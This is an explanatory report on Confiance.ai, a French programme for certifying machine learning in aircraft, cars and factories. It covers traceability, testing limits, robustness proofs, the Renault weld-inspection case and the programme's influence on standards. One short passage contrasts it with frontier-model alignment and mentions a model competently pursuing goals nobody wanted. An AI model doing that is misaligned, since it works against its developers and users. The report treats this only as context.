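# Confiance.ai, the certification of industrial AI and the safety of frontier models

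## What was Confiance.ai, and which problem was it built to solve?

Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for "trust") was a French research programme that developed methods and software tools for building machine learning into aircraft, cars, factories and other safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Work started in January 2021. The programme ended in September 2024, according to *Confiance.ai, a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* in the trade publication ActuIA, and a successor association now carries on the work.

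The launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gave a budget of 45 million euros over four years. Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, then transport minister, said 30 million of it came from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a state investment fund. Thirteen organisations founded the programme. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were research bodies: the CEA (the French atomic energy commission, which also does research in computing), the computer science institute Inria, and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. SystemX put the programme together and led it. The programme's white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), reported more than 50 partners.

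Confiance.ai was the technology pillar of a "Grand Défi" (grand challenge), a state initiative to secure, certify and improve the reliability of AI systems. The General Secretariat for Investment, a government office, ran the initiative. The second pillar was standards, which the government assigned to AFNOR, the French standards body, according to Hub France IA's *Rapport Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024). The third was the evaluation of applications. The press release linked the whole initiative to the European Union's proposed regulation of AI, for which the programme was to supply a technical framework.

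French industry already had many AI prototypes, but Emmanuelle Escorihuela, who chaired the steering committee, said at the launch that the hard step was to industrialise them for critical uses. Julien Chiaroni, who directed the Grand Défi, also distinguished critical uses from everyday ones in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021). His article quotes the remark that a machine which recommends the wrong film for Sunday evening does little more than spoil the evening. Most everyday AI has similarly low stakes, but the maker of a braking system needs what engineers call dependability, the justified ability of a system to deliver its intended service, which includes reliability, safety and maintainability. Justifying that ability is difficult because a vision model may perform very well while its maker has no argument for it that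 a certification authority would accept.

### How engineers certify critical software

Certification is the formal acceptance, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets set requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains how practice differs between industries. A new railway system needs an independent assessment of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Nobody certifies individual car equipment, but each new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, and carmakers also voluntarily follow the functional safety standard ISO 26262. The paper's working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, companies that also founded Confiance.ai.

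In aviation, the clearest example, engineers first list the aircraft's functions and judge how bad the loss of each would be, from no safety effect to catastrophic. That judgement sets the level of rigour for the software, from E up to A. DO-178C, the guidance document for airborne software, lists the objectives the developer has to meet at each level.

Traceability is central to these objectives. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how each requirement is linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. For example, if a requirement calls for a warning whenever the aircraft descends below a set height with its wheels up, an inspector can follow it to the comparison in the code and then to the test that triggers the alarm. Following requirements in this way reveals functions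 that nobody implemented. The inspector can also trace any line of code back to its requirement, which reveals code that has no reason to exist.

*No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) explains why a neural network breaks this chain. François Terrier directs programmes at CEA List, an institute of one of the founding research bodies. He argues that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it, but generally cannot do so for a value inside a neural network, because training leaves no usable trail from requirement to value and the requirement itself is usually vague. The vagueness is the more fundamental problem. A programmer can define "below a set height" exactly, but no one has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which is why developers train on examples.

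Terrier's institution had a stake in the programme, but researchers outside it reached the same conclusion. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through DO-178C objective by objective. A network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm adjusts automatically, and they judged it practically impossible to map those numbers to specific functions. DO-178C also calls for developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because untested code may hide unintended behaviour. A developer can meet this objective and learn almost nothing about a network, because its code is a short series of arithmetic operations that runs in full on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single, randomly picked test input achieved 100% coverage.

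They did find a way to certify low-criticality software under existing rules. At level D, one step above "no safety effect", DO-178C's objectives for detailed, low-level requirements do not apply, so a developer who treats the trained network as such a requirement avoids the traceability problem. This exception does not cover functions whose loss could bring down an aircraft.

The gap remained after the programme ended. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) still lists it as the point where the aviation framework fails for AI, and attributes this partly to networks that give different outputs for the same input. That explanation is too broad, because a trained network with frozen weights normally gives the same output each time. The uncertainty is about whether its outputs for new inputs match the intent of the requirement.

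### Why more testing does not fill the gap

A manufacturer cannot instead rely on testing the component as a black box to show that it meets aviation's reliability requirements. By simple arithmetic, the tests would take too long.

If a component has probability p of failing in any one trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report series of operations without complications.

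Some civil aircraft equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours. If each hour counts as one trial, 3/n must be no more than one in a billion, so n must be at least three billion failure-free hours. A single unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years to reach that total. Ten thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82 years. The result would also hold only for the version tested, so testing would have to start again if the network were retrained.

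The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli. For a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that a tester would wait on average 1.14 million years to see one failure with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They also examined the usual workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data have an even more obvious common source of error.

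Image recognition illustrates the shortfall. A million test pictures without a mistake would bound the error rate at three per million pictures, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes a million in 28 hours. This gives a sense of how far a large test set is from a billion hours. It doesn't estimate the crash rate, because successive pictures resemble each other and one misreading need not cause an accident.

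Conventional software cannot pass this kind of test either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, criticized the aviation guidance of the time for accepting evidence of a careful development process in place of a demonstration of the required failure rate, which nobody could provide. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, they wrote, but this raised the question of whether the simulator and the means of judging right answers can be trusted. Manufacturers were therefore already relying on traceability in place of a proof of reliability that no one could produce, and with a neural network they lose traceability too.

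### Limiting the conditions and proving what one can

Engineers can make the problem smaller by restricting the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The operational design domain, or ODD, states these conditions, such as weather, lighting and speed. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the programme's first year, describes two uses for it. Developers turn the domain into a list of attributes and collect training data across all of them, including rare combinations. They then check that the test data cover the same list. The ODD therefore supplies part of the specification that a learned component lacks, but not all of it, because a domain that includes pedestrians in rain still contains an enormous variety of pedestrians and rain. Mattioli and colleagues warned that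 a valid demonstration might in the worst case need millions of samples.

The other tool is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or model has a stated property for every input in a defined set. How much it can prove depends on what engineers can specify. Terrier notes that a mathematical specification exists for a collision-avoidance system such as ACAS Xu, so the task is to prove that the network satisfies it. The difficulty is the number of cases the proof has to cover. No such specification exists for image recognition, so engineers assess robustness instead, the degree to which a model's output stays correct when its input is disturbed. They define a disturbance, such as a range of brightness, and try to prove that the model's decision does not change within it. Such a proof is useful, but it does not show that the decision is correct, since a model may misread a picture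 in the same way at every brightness.

### The scope the programme chose

*The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) gives the clearest statement of the problem Confiance.ai took on. It describes five "walls" into which AI might crash: trust, energy, safety, human interaction and "inhumanity". It takes an industrial view of these walls, as obstacles to the progress and adoption of AI. Any one of them could bring on a new "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest like those of the 1970s and 1990s.

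The programme used the word "trust" to leave room for many concerns, from fairness to privacy. According to the paper, "trustworthy" could in practice be understood as "safe", at least in the early phases. The programme considered embedded systems from the start, so it had to account for limits on memory, energy and computing time. The team grouped more than 40 technical challenges under three headings: engineering systems with AI components, data, and interaction with humans. One challenge was to build components that monitor their own operational design domain (ODD), with an alert when the system nears the edge of that domain and a mechanism that stops it once it is outside.

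Confiance.ai planned to start with applications of low criticality and reach high criticality by 2024, according to its slides, *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021). The first year dealt with neural networks for images, time series and structured data in low-criticality applications, for example those with a human still in the loop. The first industrial test cases came from this group.

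The fifth wall is "inhumanity", by which Braunschweig and colleagues mean that machines lack the common sense, causal reasoning, and slow, deliberate thinking (what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2) that people have naturally. They wrote that these issues could completely change the safety of AI, but left them out because the work seemed to need long-term research.

The paper never discusses the danger of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and it contains no decision to leave that danger out. It cites Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of AI, only once, in passing, as a work on the compatibility of machines and humans. By its own account, the paper treats that subject differently, under the interaction wall. In the paper, this wall concerns misunderstandings between operator and machine, such as an ambiguous request that leads a system to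 target a friendly vehicle.

Comparing Confiance.ai with other AI safety work requires two terms from outside the programme's vocabulary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A weld inspector built on a neural network has one task and a fixed kind of input, and engineers worry that it will do the task badly. Users give a frontier model tasks that nobody can list in advance, and its developer also has to worry that it will competently pursue something no one wanted. Confiance.ai did not set out to work on frontier models. According to its 2024 white paper, the programme did not address generative AI, which produces text or images, though some of its results carry over. A successor research project has taken up the subject.

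## What did its methods achieve on industrial test cases?

Confiance.ai's methods gave engineers better evidence about machine-learning components, such as which disturbances a model withstands and when it should hand over to a person. The published results come mostly from prototypes or from uses where a person still checks the output. No published account from the programme reports that an authority has certified a safety-critical system built with the method.

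The programme wanted test cases from real products. Braunschweig and colleagues set four conditions for a case: AI had to perform the function, some authority had to have doubts about accepting it, the team needed access to the data, and the product's owner had to help judge the tools. The team needed the owner's help because it had to learn which arguments would convince the people who approve the product. Renault's weld inspection is the best-documented case.

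### The method, step by step

Awadid, Robert and Langlois, in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (2024), organised the method around the V-cycle, a standard engineering scheme in which a team specifies a system from the top down, builds it, and then checks each level against its specification from the bottom up. They took the overall structure from draft standards and the details about machine learning from the programme's own research.

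Engineers start with the system's intended purpose and derive a list of requirements from it. At Renault, cameras photograph welds on the vehicle's chassis, and a human operator judges them. According to *Renault Welding inspection*, a page from the programme's successor, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, the AI should reduce the operator's workload. It labels each photo OK, KO (defective) or unknown, and the operator reviews only the KO and unknown photos. A defective weld must never pass as OK. Mattioli and colleagues want performance requirements stated in numbers, with tolerances, but this requirement has no tolerance, and no finite set of tests can demonstrate that the system meets it.

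The team then sets the operating conditions and will later check its data and tests against them. For the welds, brightness must be between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation at most 10 degrees either way, and shift at most 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. Blur may vary, with no numerical limit. The model should answer "unknown" to any photo outside these conditions.

The data step produces a documented dataset. Renault's has about 114,000 photos of 12 types of weld seam. Each photo has a record of its seam, sharpness and brightness, whether an expert or an operator labelled it, and a checksum that reveals any later alteration. Only 1.4% of the photos show a defect, so a model that labelled every weld OK would be right 98.6% of the time but miss every defect. The small number of defects also limits what a test can show. By the 3/n rule, a flawless result on all 1,600 or so defective welds would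 show only that the model misses fewer than about one in 530. A real test would give a weaker guarantee, because engineers have to keep most of those photos for training.

The evidence for the model itself is a record of the chosen design and training settings. Renault used neural networks partly because people without software expertise can train them. Mattioli and colleagues suggest engineers could treat the training data and the network's parameters as detailed requirements. This would fill a gap in the documentation but would not restore traceability.

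Evaluation adds test results and sometimes proofs. At deployment, engineers have to show that those results still hold on the final hardware. Terrier points out that a network optimised for an embedded computer may no longer match the version they checked. Monitoring supplies evidence from operation, such as inputs outside the stated conditions or a gradual drift in the data. Engineers combine all this in an assurance case, much like the safety case for a new railway system.

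Tests of the complete chain came late in the programme. In early 2024, Awadid and colleagues wrote that the method did not yet cover every step. The teams had tried each technique separately on a use case but had not run several in succession on the same one. That March, IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) presented the Renault case as the first end-to-end evaluation but gave no measurements from it. The announcement also introduced a catalogue of tools in nine groups, including data management, robustness, explainability and uncertainty. The catalogue and its documentation grew to 50 tools and more than 130 guidelines, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025).

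### Testing the weld inspector

Renault's classifier performed very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it. They were especially reluctant to use it on critical welds that an operator was already checking. Their caution was reasonable, because a high average score does not show how well the classifier works when the line vibrates or a lamp fails.

The programme therefore simulated such faults in photos of welds: different lighting, loss of focus, motion blur, and dead pixels or columns in the sensor. Engineers increased each disturbance and plotted how the errors grew, to show where a model starts to fail. Braunschweig and colleagues acknowledged that the tool could not determine which disturbances were relevant, how strong they would realistically be, or how the curve related to the factory's quality requirement. The team needed the product's owner to answer those questions.

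CEA List automated this kind of test in a tool called AIMOS. CEA List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes how it generated weld photos of varying quality and ranked several models by how stable their answers were. This ranking helps an engineer choose between models, but even the most stable one may not be good enough.

The programme also produced explanation maps, which highlight the parts of a photo that most influenced a decision. The methods it tried, including RISE, LIME and occlusion, hide or alter parts of the photo and measure how the model's answer changes. The maps showed that the classifier relied mainly on a particular part of the weld. Such maps can reveal that a model relies on the background, and they give a quality manager some reason to believe that a decision is based on the relevant part of the photo. But a model can use the relevant part and still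 misclassify it. After trying about a dozen explanation methods, Braunschweig and colleagues found that none fully solved the problem.

Monitoring sends the operator photos that the model should not judge, such as very blurred or obstructed ones. It gives less protection against the model misjudging a clear photo. For example, it may not flag a sharp, well-lit photo of an unusual defect.

There is no public evidence that Renault adopted the weld inspector. CEA-List reported that Renault planned to integrate AIMOS into its quality control, but AIMOS is the testing tool, not the inspector. In 2025, the contest page *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* still described the inspection as "consistently performed by a human operator" for legal reasons related to user safety. Renault uses AI widely for other checks. Renault Group's *Artificial intelligence and the automotive industry at the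 heart of our strategy* reports more than 3,000 AI-assisted inspections on its production lines and sets a target of 1,000 per plant by 2027. It mentions neither the weld inspector nor Confiance.ai.

### Testing samples and proving a property

The disturbance tests check local robustness on a sample of disturbed inputs. Let f(x) be the label a model gives to input x. The model is locally robust at x, within distance ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ no further than ε from x. For images, the distance might be the largest change in the brightness of any single pixel.

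Testing can disprove the property by finding one of these inputs that changes the label, but it can't prove the property, because there are far too many inputs to try them all. A full-HD greyscale photo has about two million pixels. If each pixel can become one level brighter, become one level darker or stay the same, the number of possible photos has nearly a million digits.

A proof covers every permitted change at once by calculating with ranges. Suppose a tiny model flags a defect whenever 2a − b is above zero, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. In one photo, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If each may change by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, so 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. That range is above zero, so no permitted change can alter the decision. In a real network, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer and may include zero even when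 no permitted change would alter the decision. Engineers then have to split the ranges and calculate again, which soon takes a lot of computation. Awadid and colleagues therefore recommend testing first and attempting a proof only once the test results are satisfactory.

Engineers can also build some robustness into the model. The programme proposed using 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than their input does. If such a network flags a defect whenever its score is above zero, and a photo scores 0.3, no change to the photo smaller than 0.3 can reverse the decision.

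A larger ε is not always better. A hairline crack may change only a few pixels, and if ε is large enough to include that change, a model that is robust to every change within ε has to give the cracked weld the same label as the sound one.

### What can engineers prove about different kinds of AI?

Terrier distinguishes three situations. The first is symbolic AI, which consists of explicit rules or constraints with an exact mathematical meaning and so is well suited to proof. But an application may contain a huge number of rules with no hierarchy, and its developers often have not specified what the whole application should do. Terrier thinks they can address these problems if they work with verification specialists from the start.

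Some learned systems, such as ACAS Xu, also have a formal specification. Airbus supplied this collision-avoidance system for drones as a test case, using neural networks in place of a large look-up table. Terrier thinks it is possible in theory to prove that the system meets its specification, despite the number of cases the proof has to cover.

The ACAS Xu result that CEA-List published came from testing. AIMOS checked 45 networks for symmetry, meaning that a network should mirror its avoidance manoeuvre when another aircraft approaches from the mirror-image angle. This test is convenient because nobody needs to know the right manoeuvre in advance, but a network could pass by giving the wrong manoeuvre on both sides. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95% stable, and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable. *CAISAR* (2022), a paper on CEA-List's verification platform, called the networks'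 sensitivity to symmetry "low, but noticeable", which is fair for the 42 but too mild for the other three.

Terrier reports a stronger result from an application that deals with anchor-line ruptures on Technip Energies' offshore drilling platforms. Formal analysis demonstrated the domain in which the system meets its specification and showed that it is robust to realistic disturbances of the input data. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the kind of proof that engineers use for conventional critical software.

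In the third situation, a learned system such as the weld inspector has no formal specification, so engineers can prove only that it is stable under defined disturbances. Terrier thinks the simulator could serve as the specification for systems trained in simulation, although the proof would then be only as reliable as the simulator.

### Air Liquide and Thales

Air Liquide uses a model to count bottles for its inventory, but rain, snow and darkness made the count less reliable. IRT SystemX reported that the company used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the pictures and turn night scenes into day scenes. The counting model needed no retraining. Errors during night shifts fell, and precision rose above 98%.

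In machine learning, precision usually means the share of detected objects that are real. If it means that here, the figure doesn't account for bottles the model missed. IRT SystemX reported neither the number of missed bottles nor the error rate before the change. The result is useful for stock control, where a mistake means a wrong inventory. A safety-critical application would also need evidence about the image generator, because the generator could add or erase an object before the counting model processes the image.

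Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial images. It checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and used the programme's trust attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. IRT SystemX described these as initial steps towards industrial use and gave no performance figures.

### The welding challenge and its trust score

In 2025, the successor organisation turned Renault's problem into a public contest. Participants received 22,851 photos of three weld seams, and 500 of the photos showed defects. The European Trustworthy AI Association reported that the aggregate trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions.

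The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* explains how the organisers calculated that score. They measured six attributes, rescaled each one, and took a weighted average:

| Attribute | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Correct labels, cost of errors and speed |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Stability under blur, lighting changes, rotation and shifts |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | Recognition of photos unfit for a decision |
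| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Results on types of weld absent from training |
| Drift | 0.05 | Results as conditions gradually worsen |

The organisers penalised a missed defect a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm, deducting 3,000 points for passing a defective weld and 30 for a false alarm. Models that label everything OK get a very low total. However, this penalty makes up only 40% of the performance attribute in the published formula. The rest comes from a conventional accuracy measure. The organisers later chose the F1 score for this, which gives missed defects and false alarms equal weight.

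The formula has no minimum score for any attribute, so the weighted average can also hide a serious weakness. A model with 50 for performance and 100 for everything else gets 0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 100 = 85, the same total as a model with 85 on every attribute. A model could score zero on both generalisation and drift and still reach 90.

The total score also does not show how many defective welds a model wrongly accepted, which is the most important number for the intended purpose. In the organisers' examples, a model that scores about 90 mislabels 2.5% to 5% of photos, and only 2.2% of the contest photos show a defect.

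Part of the difficulty is the idea of a single score for trust. Agnes Delaborde, of the French national metrology laboratory, warned in a talk at a Confiance.ai session that trust has many aspects "not measurable in themselves". She treated it as an aggregation of factors (Delaborde, 2022). A review of the options, *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, adds that the criteria often overlap or conflict. In the welding score, for example, the same kinds of classification error count under several attributes.

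Other ways of combining scores can limit the problem. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, also uses a weighted sum, but caps the total at 30 if any of three critical scores falls below a set level. The programme had also explored alternatives. In *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (2024), Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues used a form of algebra that replaces addition with taking a minimum or maximum, so that when the minimum is used, the weakest attribute determines the result.

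The contest's robustness tests did not match the stated operating conditions either. The organisers rotated photos by up to 30 degrees, three times the stated limit. They shifted photos by at most 20 pixels in each direction, although the conditions allow about 100. They set the limits for blur and brightness by eye. Explainability was a planned criterion but is missing from the final formula.

The rise in score from 30 to 85 is hard to interpret. Participants could see their scores and revise their models, so some of the gain may reflect adaptation to the test. The organisers also rescaled the score on 13 June 2025, and the association gives no dates for the two figures, so they may be on different scales. Even a perfect result would leave doubt about safety. The standard test set was a fifth of the data and would contain about 100 defective welds. By the 3/n rule, a model that caught them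 all could still miss up to 3% of defects.

### Has an authority certified a system built this way?

Braunschweig and colleagues wrote that the programme's immediate goal was to supply methods and tools for certification, not certified products. They described many of the test applications as still under development or at the proof-of-concept stage, and did not expect companies to integrate them into critical systems soon.

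The later cases included more demanding applications, such as object detection for autonomous driving and autonomous landing. The association lists these among about a dozen cases on which partners "applied and validated" the programme's resources. "Validated" here refers to the methods and tools, and does not mean that an authority accepted a car or an aircraft. In November 2025, the association was still inviting certification bodies to run pilots with industrial partners "ahead of standards".

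The methods may have had unpublished successes, because partners could also try them on confidential products and judge the results internally. Internal approval could be valuable to a company, but it is not a certificate from an independent authority. A company that had obtained such a certificate for a safety-critical learned system would have had good reason to announce it.

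## How much has it changed French industry and technical standards?

Confiance.ai has influenced how at least one large French company describes its engineering, and a new association maintains its tools. There is much less evidence that companies use the method on the products they sell, and the published accounts don't trace any clause of a technical standard to the programme's work.

### Use inside companies

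Thales is the best-documented case. In January 2026 it published *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper on how it builds AI for aircraft, defence and security. The paper cites Confiance.ai and reprints the programme's diagram of a "W-shaped" lifecycle, which places two V-cycles side by side. In the first V, engineers train and check a model on development computers. In the second, they install it on the hardware it will use in the aircraft or vehicle, repeat the original tests, and measure memory use, power consumption and the longest time a calculation can take, because a model that passed on a server may respond too slowly on an embedded chip.

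The white paper shows that the programme influenced Thales' stated method, but it names no product built with that method. Some of the method may also be older than the programme. Thales credits the W shape to 2021 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and had launched its own approach to trustworthy AI in 2019. The white paper's lead author, Juliette Mattioli, also wrote several of the programme's papers, so the same people were developing the company's method and the shared one.

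According to the white paper, going through the whole lifecycle for every update takes too long and costs too much when a model has to change often. For example, an enemy might cover its tanks with vegetation overnight, and a detector would start to miss them. Thales wants companies and approval authorities to research ways of qualifying small changes faster. Until they find one, a team that updates its model every week cannot follow the method in full.

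A later overview, Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026), reports "first concrete applications" of the programme's results, notably at Thales, where they help explain the output of object detection algorithms. Thales is describing its own use here, and it gives no product, number of teams or measured benefit. The passage may refer to the company's test case on aerial images. Thales also reports that it has built AI into more than a hundred products and services, but doesn't say how many followed the Confiance.ai method.

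For the other founding companies, the record consists mostly of the test cases. Air Liquide's bottle count is the clearest case of use. The only evidence for Renault is a reported plan to adopt the AIMOS testing tool.

A successful trial is weak evidence of later use. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, describes another state scheme, "Challenges IA", which helped ten companies and seven public bodies try out AI. An evaluation by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate found that sponsors later adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously assessed how robust it was for the intended use. Confiance.ai built tools for that kind of assessment, so the finding supports the rationale for the programme. It also gives a rough idea of how often state-funded AI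 prototypes are not adopted.

### What the national audit office found

Confiance.ai takes up only a few lines of the Cour des comptes' report on France's AI strategy as a whole. The report credits the programme with publishing more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online, at various levels of maturity, and a white paper in 2022. It gives no figures on how many companies use the components.

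It criticises how the state managed its two grand challenges on AI, one on medical diagnosis and the other the initiative to which Confiance.ai belonged. The auditors found that the challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the state then kept incomplete records of the funding and results. They add that the strategy's support for businesses in those years never had an evaluation comparable to the one they had published on its research. These gaps help explain why so much of the evidence on Confiance.ai comes from its own members.

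The auditors also found real progress on trust and mixed results in embedded AI, but they were assessing a later phase of the strategy, from 2023 to 2025. They discuss Confiance.ai in the chapter on the earlier phase. The mixed results concern separate funding, chiefly 65.6 million euros for embedded AI components and 50 million for a European microelectronics project. The state also allocated 18.4 million to DeepGreen, an open-source platform for "embedded and trustworthy" AI. DeepGreen is separate from Confiance.ai, though their descriptions are similar, and the auditors say its real effect has yet to be assessed. As evidence of progress on trust, they cite France's part in European test facilities and the creation of its AI security institute.

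### Survival of the tools

Research software often stops working soon after its funding ends, because nobody updates it as the programs around it change. When Confiance.ai closed in September 2024, its members planned to maintain the results, continue the research and promote industrial use across Europe, according to ActuIA. Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and IRT SystemX then led a one-year incubation with support from France 2030, a state investment plan. The successor was first called the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, and IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI Summit 2025* advertised its main event under that name. In September 2025 its members founded the European Trustworthy AI Association in Brussels as an international non-profit.

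Five of the nine founding companies helped to lead the incubation. The other four, Airbus, Atos, Renault and Valeo, may still be using the tools. They may have kept internal copies, and the association publishes its software under open-source licences, so any company can use it without joining. A leading role shows that a company thought the tools worth some of its own effort after the research programme ended, but it doesn't prove that the company used them on a product.

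The European Trustworthy AI Association reported about 30 software releases over four quarterly cycles, so someone was maintaining at least part of the catalogue. The catalogue's 50 tools are about half the number of components that the auditors counted, but one tool may contain several components, so this doesn't mean that half were lost. More than 30 organisations had joined the association by November 2025, including research laboratories in eight countries and companies in defence, services, education and certification. Members share the cost of maintenance, expert support and training.

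None of these numbers measures how much engineers use the tools. A release shows that a developer changed the software, and a membership shows that an organisation wanted to take part. A better measure would be the number of engineering teams that have used a tool to support a decision about a product, but the association does not report that number.

In 2026 the association planned to recruit more members across Europe and add tools those members had developed. CERTAIN's *2nd Trusted AI Day*, the programme of a German conference held that February, lists the association's president and scientific coordinator as speakers and mentions a summit planned in the Netherlands later that year. The association's profile on the business networking site b2match, *European Trustworthy AI Association*, gives no newer membership figure. The association compares its task to Sisyphus's, because new AI techniques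 keep creating new uses and new problems of trust. The catalogue will therefore lose value unless members keep paying for research as well as maintenance.

### Aviation standards

A standard could spread the programme's ideas to companies that have never heard of it. In aviation, the main work takes place in a joint committee of two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE (group WG-114) and SAE International in the United States (group G-34). The committee's main draft, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the SAE series), sets out a process for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning and getting them approved. It is meant to fill the gap DO-178C leaves for learned components.

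The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration that they aimed to publish it in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. The committee's work plan, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, schedules a supporting document for mid-2027, along with a study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Even after ED-324 is published, aviation authorities will have to recognise it before a manufacturer can rely on it for approval.

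EUROCAE lists one chair of the standards committee from Airbus and one from Thales, both founding companies of Confiance.ai. The Thales chair, Fateh Kaakai, co-wrote the company's January 2026 white paper, which cites a 2023 article on operational design domains in aviation. Kaakai wrote that article with colleagues including E. Escorihuela, apparently the Emmanuelle Escorihuela who chaired the programme's steering committee. These people were well placed to bring the programme's results into the standards committee.

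But the committee dates from 2019, about two years before Confiance.ai started work. It published its first document, a statement of concerns about AI in aircraft, in April 2021, when the programme was four months old. As major aerospace manufacturers, Airbus and Thales would probably have had seats on the committee anyway. Both had also worked on the subject in DEEL, a project by French and Quebec researchers that produced *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Thales had contributed to DEEL since 2018.

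Draft standards also influenced the programme, since Awadid and colleagues took the overall structure of its method from them. If ED-324 turns out to resemble that method, that will not establish which came first.

Aviation guidance has other French sources. EASA managed a two-year study called MLEAP, which looked for concrete ways to show that a machine-learning system meets its requirements. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU research funding. LNE's Agnes Delaborde also co-wrote one of Confiance.ai's early papers, so an idea could have reached EASA from the same experts without going through the programme.

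It is plausible that Confiance.ai influenced aviation standards, but nobody can say how much without dated working papers showing that a proposal from the programme entered a draft and stayed in the final text.

### European and international standards

For most other industries, the most important standards are those written to support the EU's AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them in a joint committee called JTC 21. Products built to a harmonised standard, as this type is called, are presumed to conform with the EU law it supports, so a company that follows one doesn't have to work out for itself how to meet the law's general requirements.

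Bertrand Braunschweig is the clearest link between that committee and the programme. He coordinated Confiance.ai's scientific work, now does the same for the association, and has been co-editor of a European standard on AI risk management. CERTAIN described the standard as forthcoming in February 2026. An editor influences the wording, but the committee has to agree on the text, so his role does not show which requirements came from the programme.

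The association has a working group that organises contributions to CEN-CENELEC and ISO, the international standards organisation. Its published summary doesn't name any standard that the group has changed. AFNOR was also bringing companies into European and international committees under the grand challenge's separate standards pillar, so a French engineer could be on one of them because of AFNOR's work, the programme's, or the employer's own decision.

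AFNOR wrote a reference document on frugal AI, which aims to use less energy and computing power. In late 2025 the Cour des comptes reported that this document was about to become an international standard. Anyone can trace AFNOR's contribution by comparing the document with the resulting standard. The accounts of Confiance.ai do not show a comparable path from any of its guidelines to an ISO text.

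In 2022 the programme also planned a Franco-German label for trustworthy AI with VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. ActuIA described the label as aligned with the coming European rules. A label can reach the market sooner than a standard, because two organisations can agree on its criteria without waiting for a European committee. The planned label's later history is unclear, since neither the association's 2025 summary nor Thales' 2026 list of the programme's results mentions it. The partners may have dropped the idea or absorbed it into other work.

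### Does the AI Act create demand for the method?

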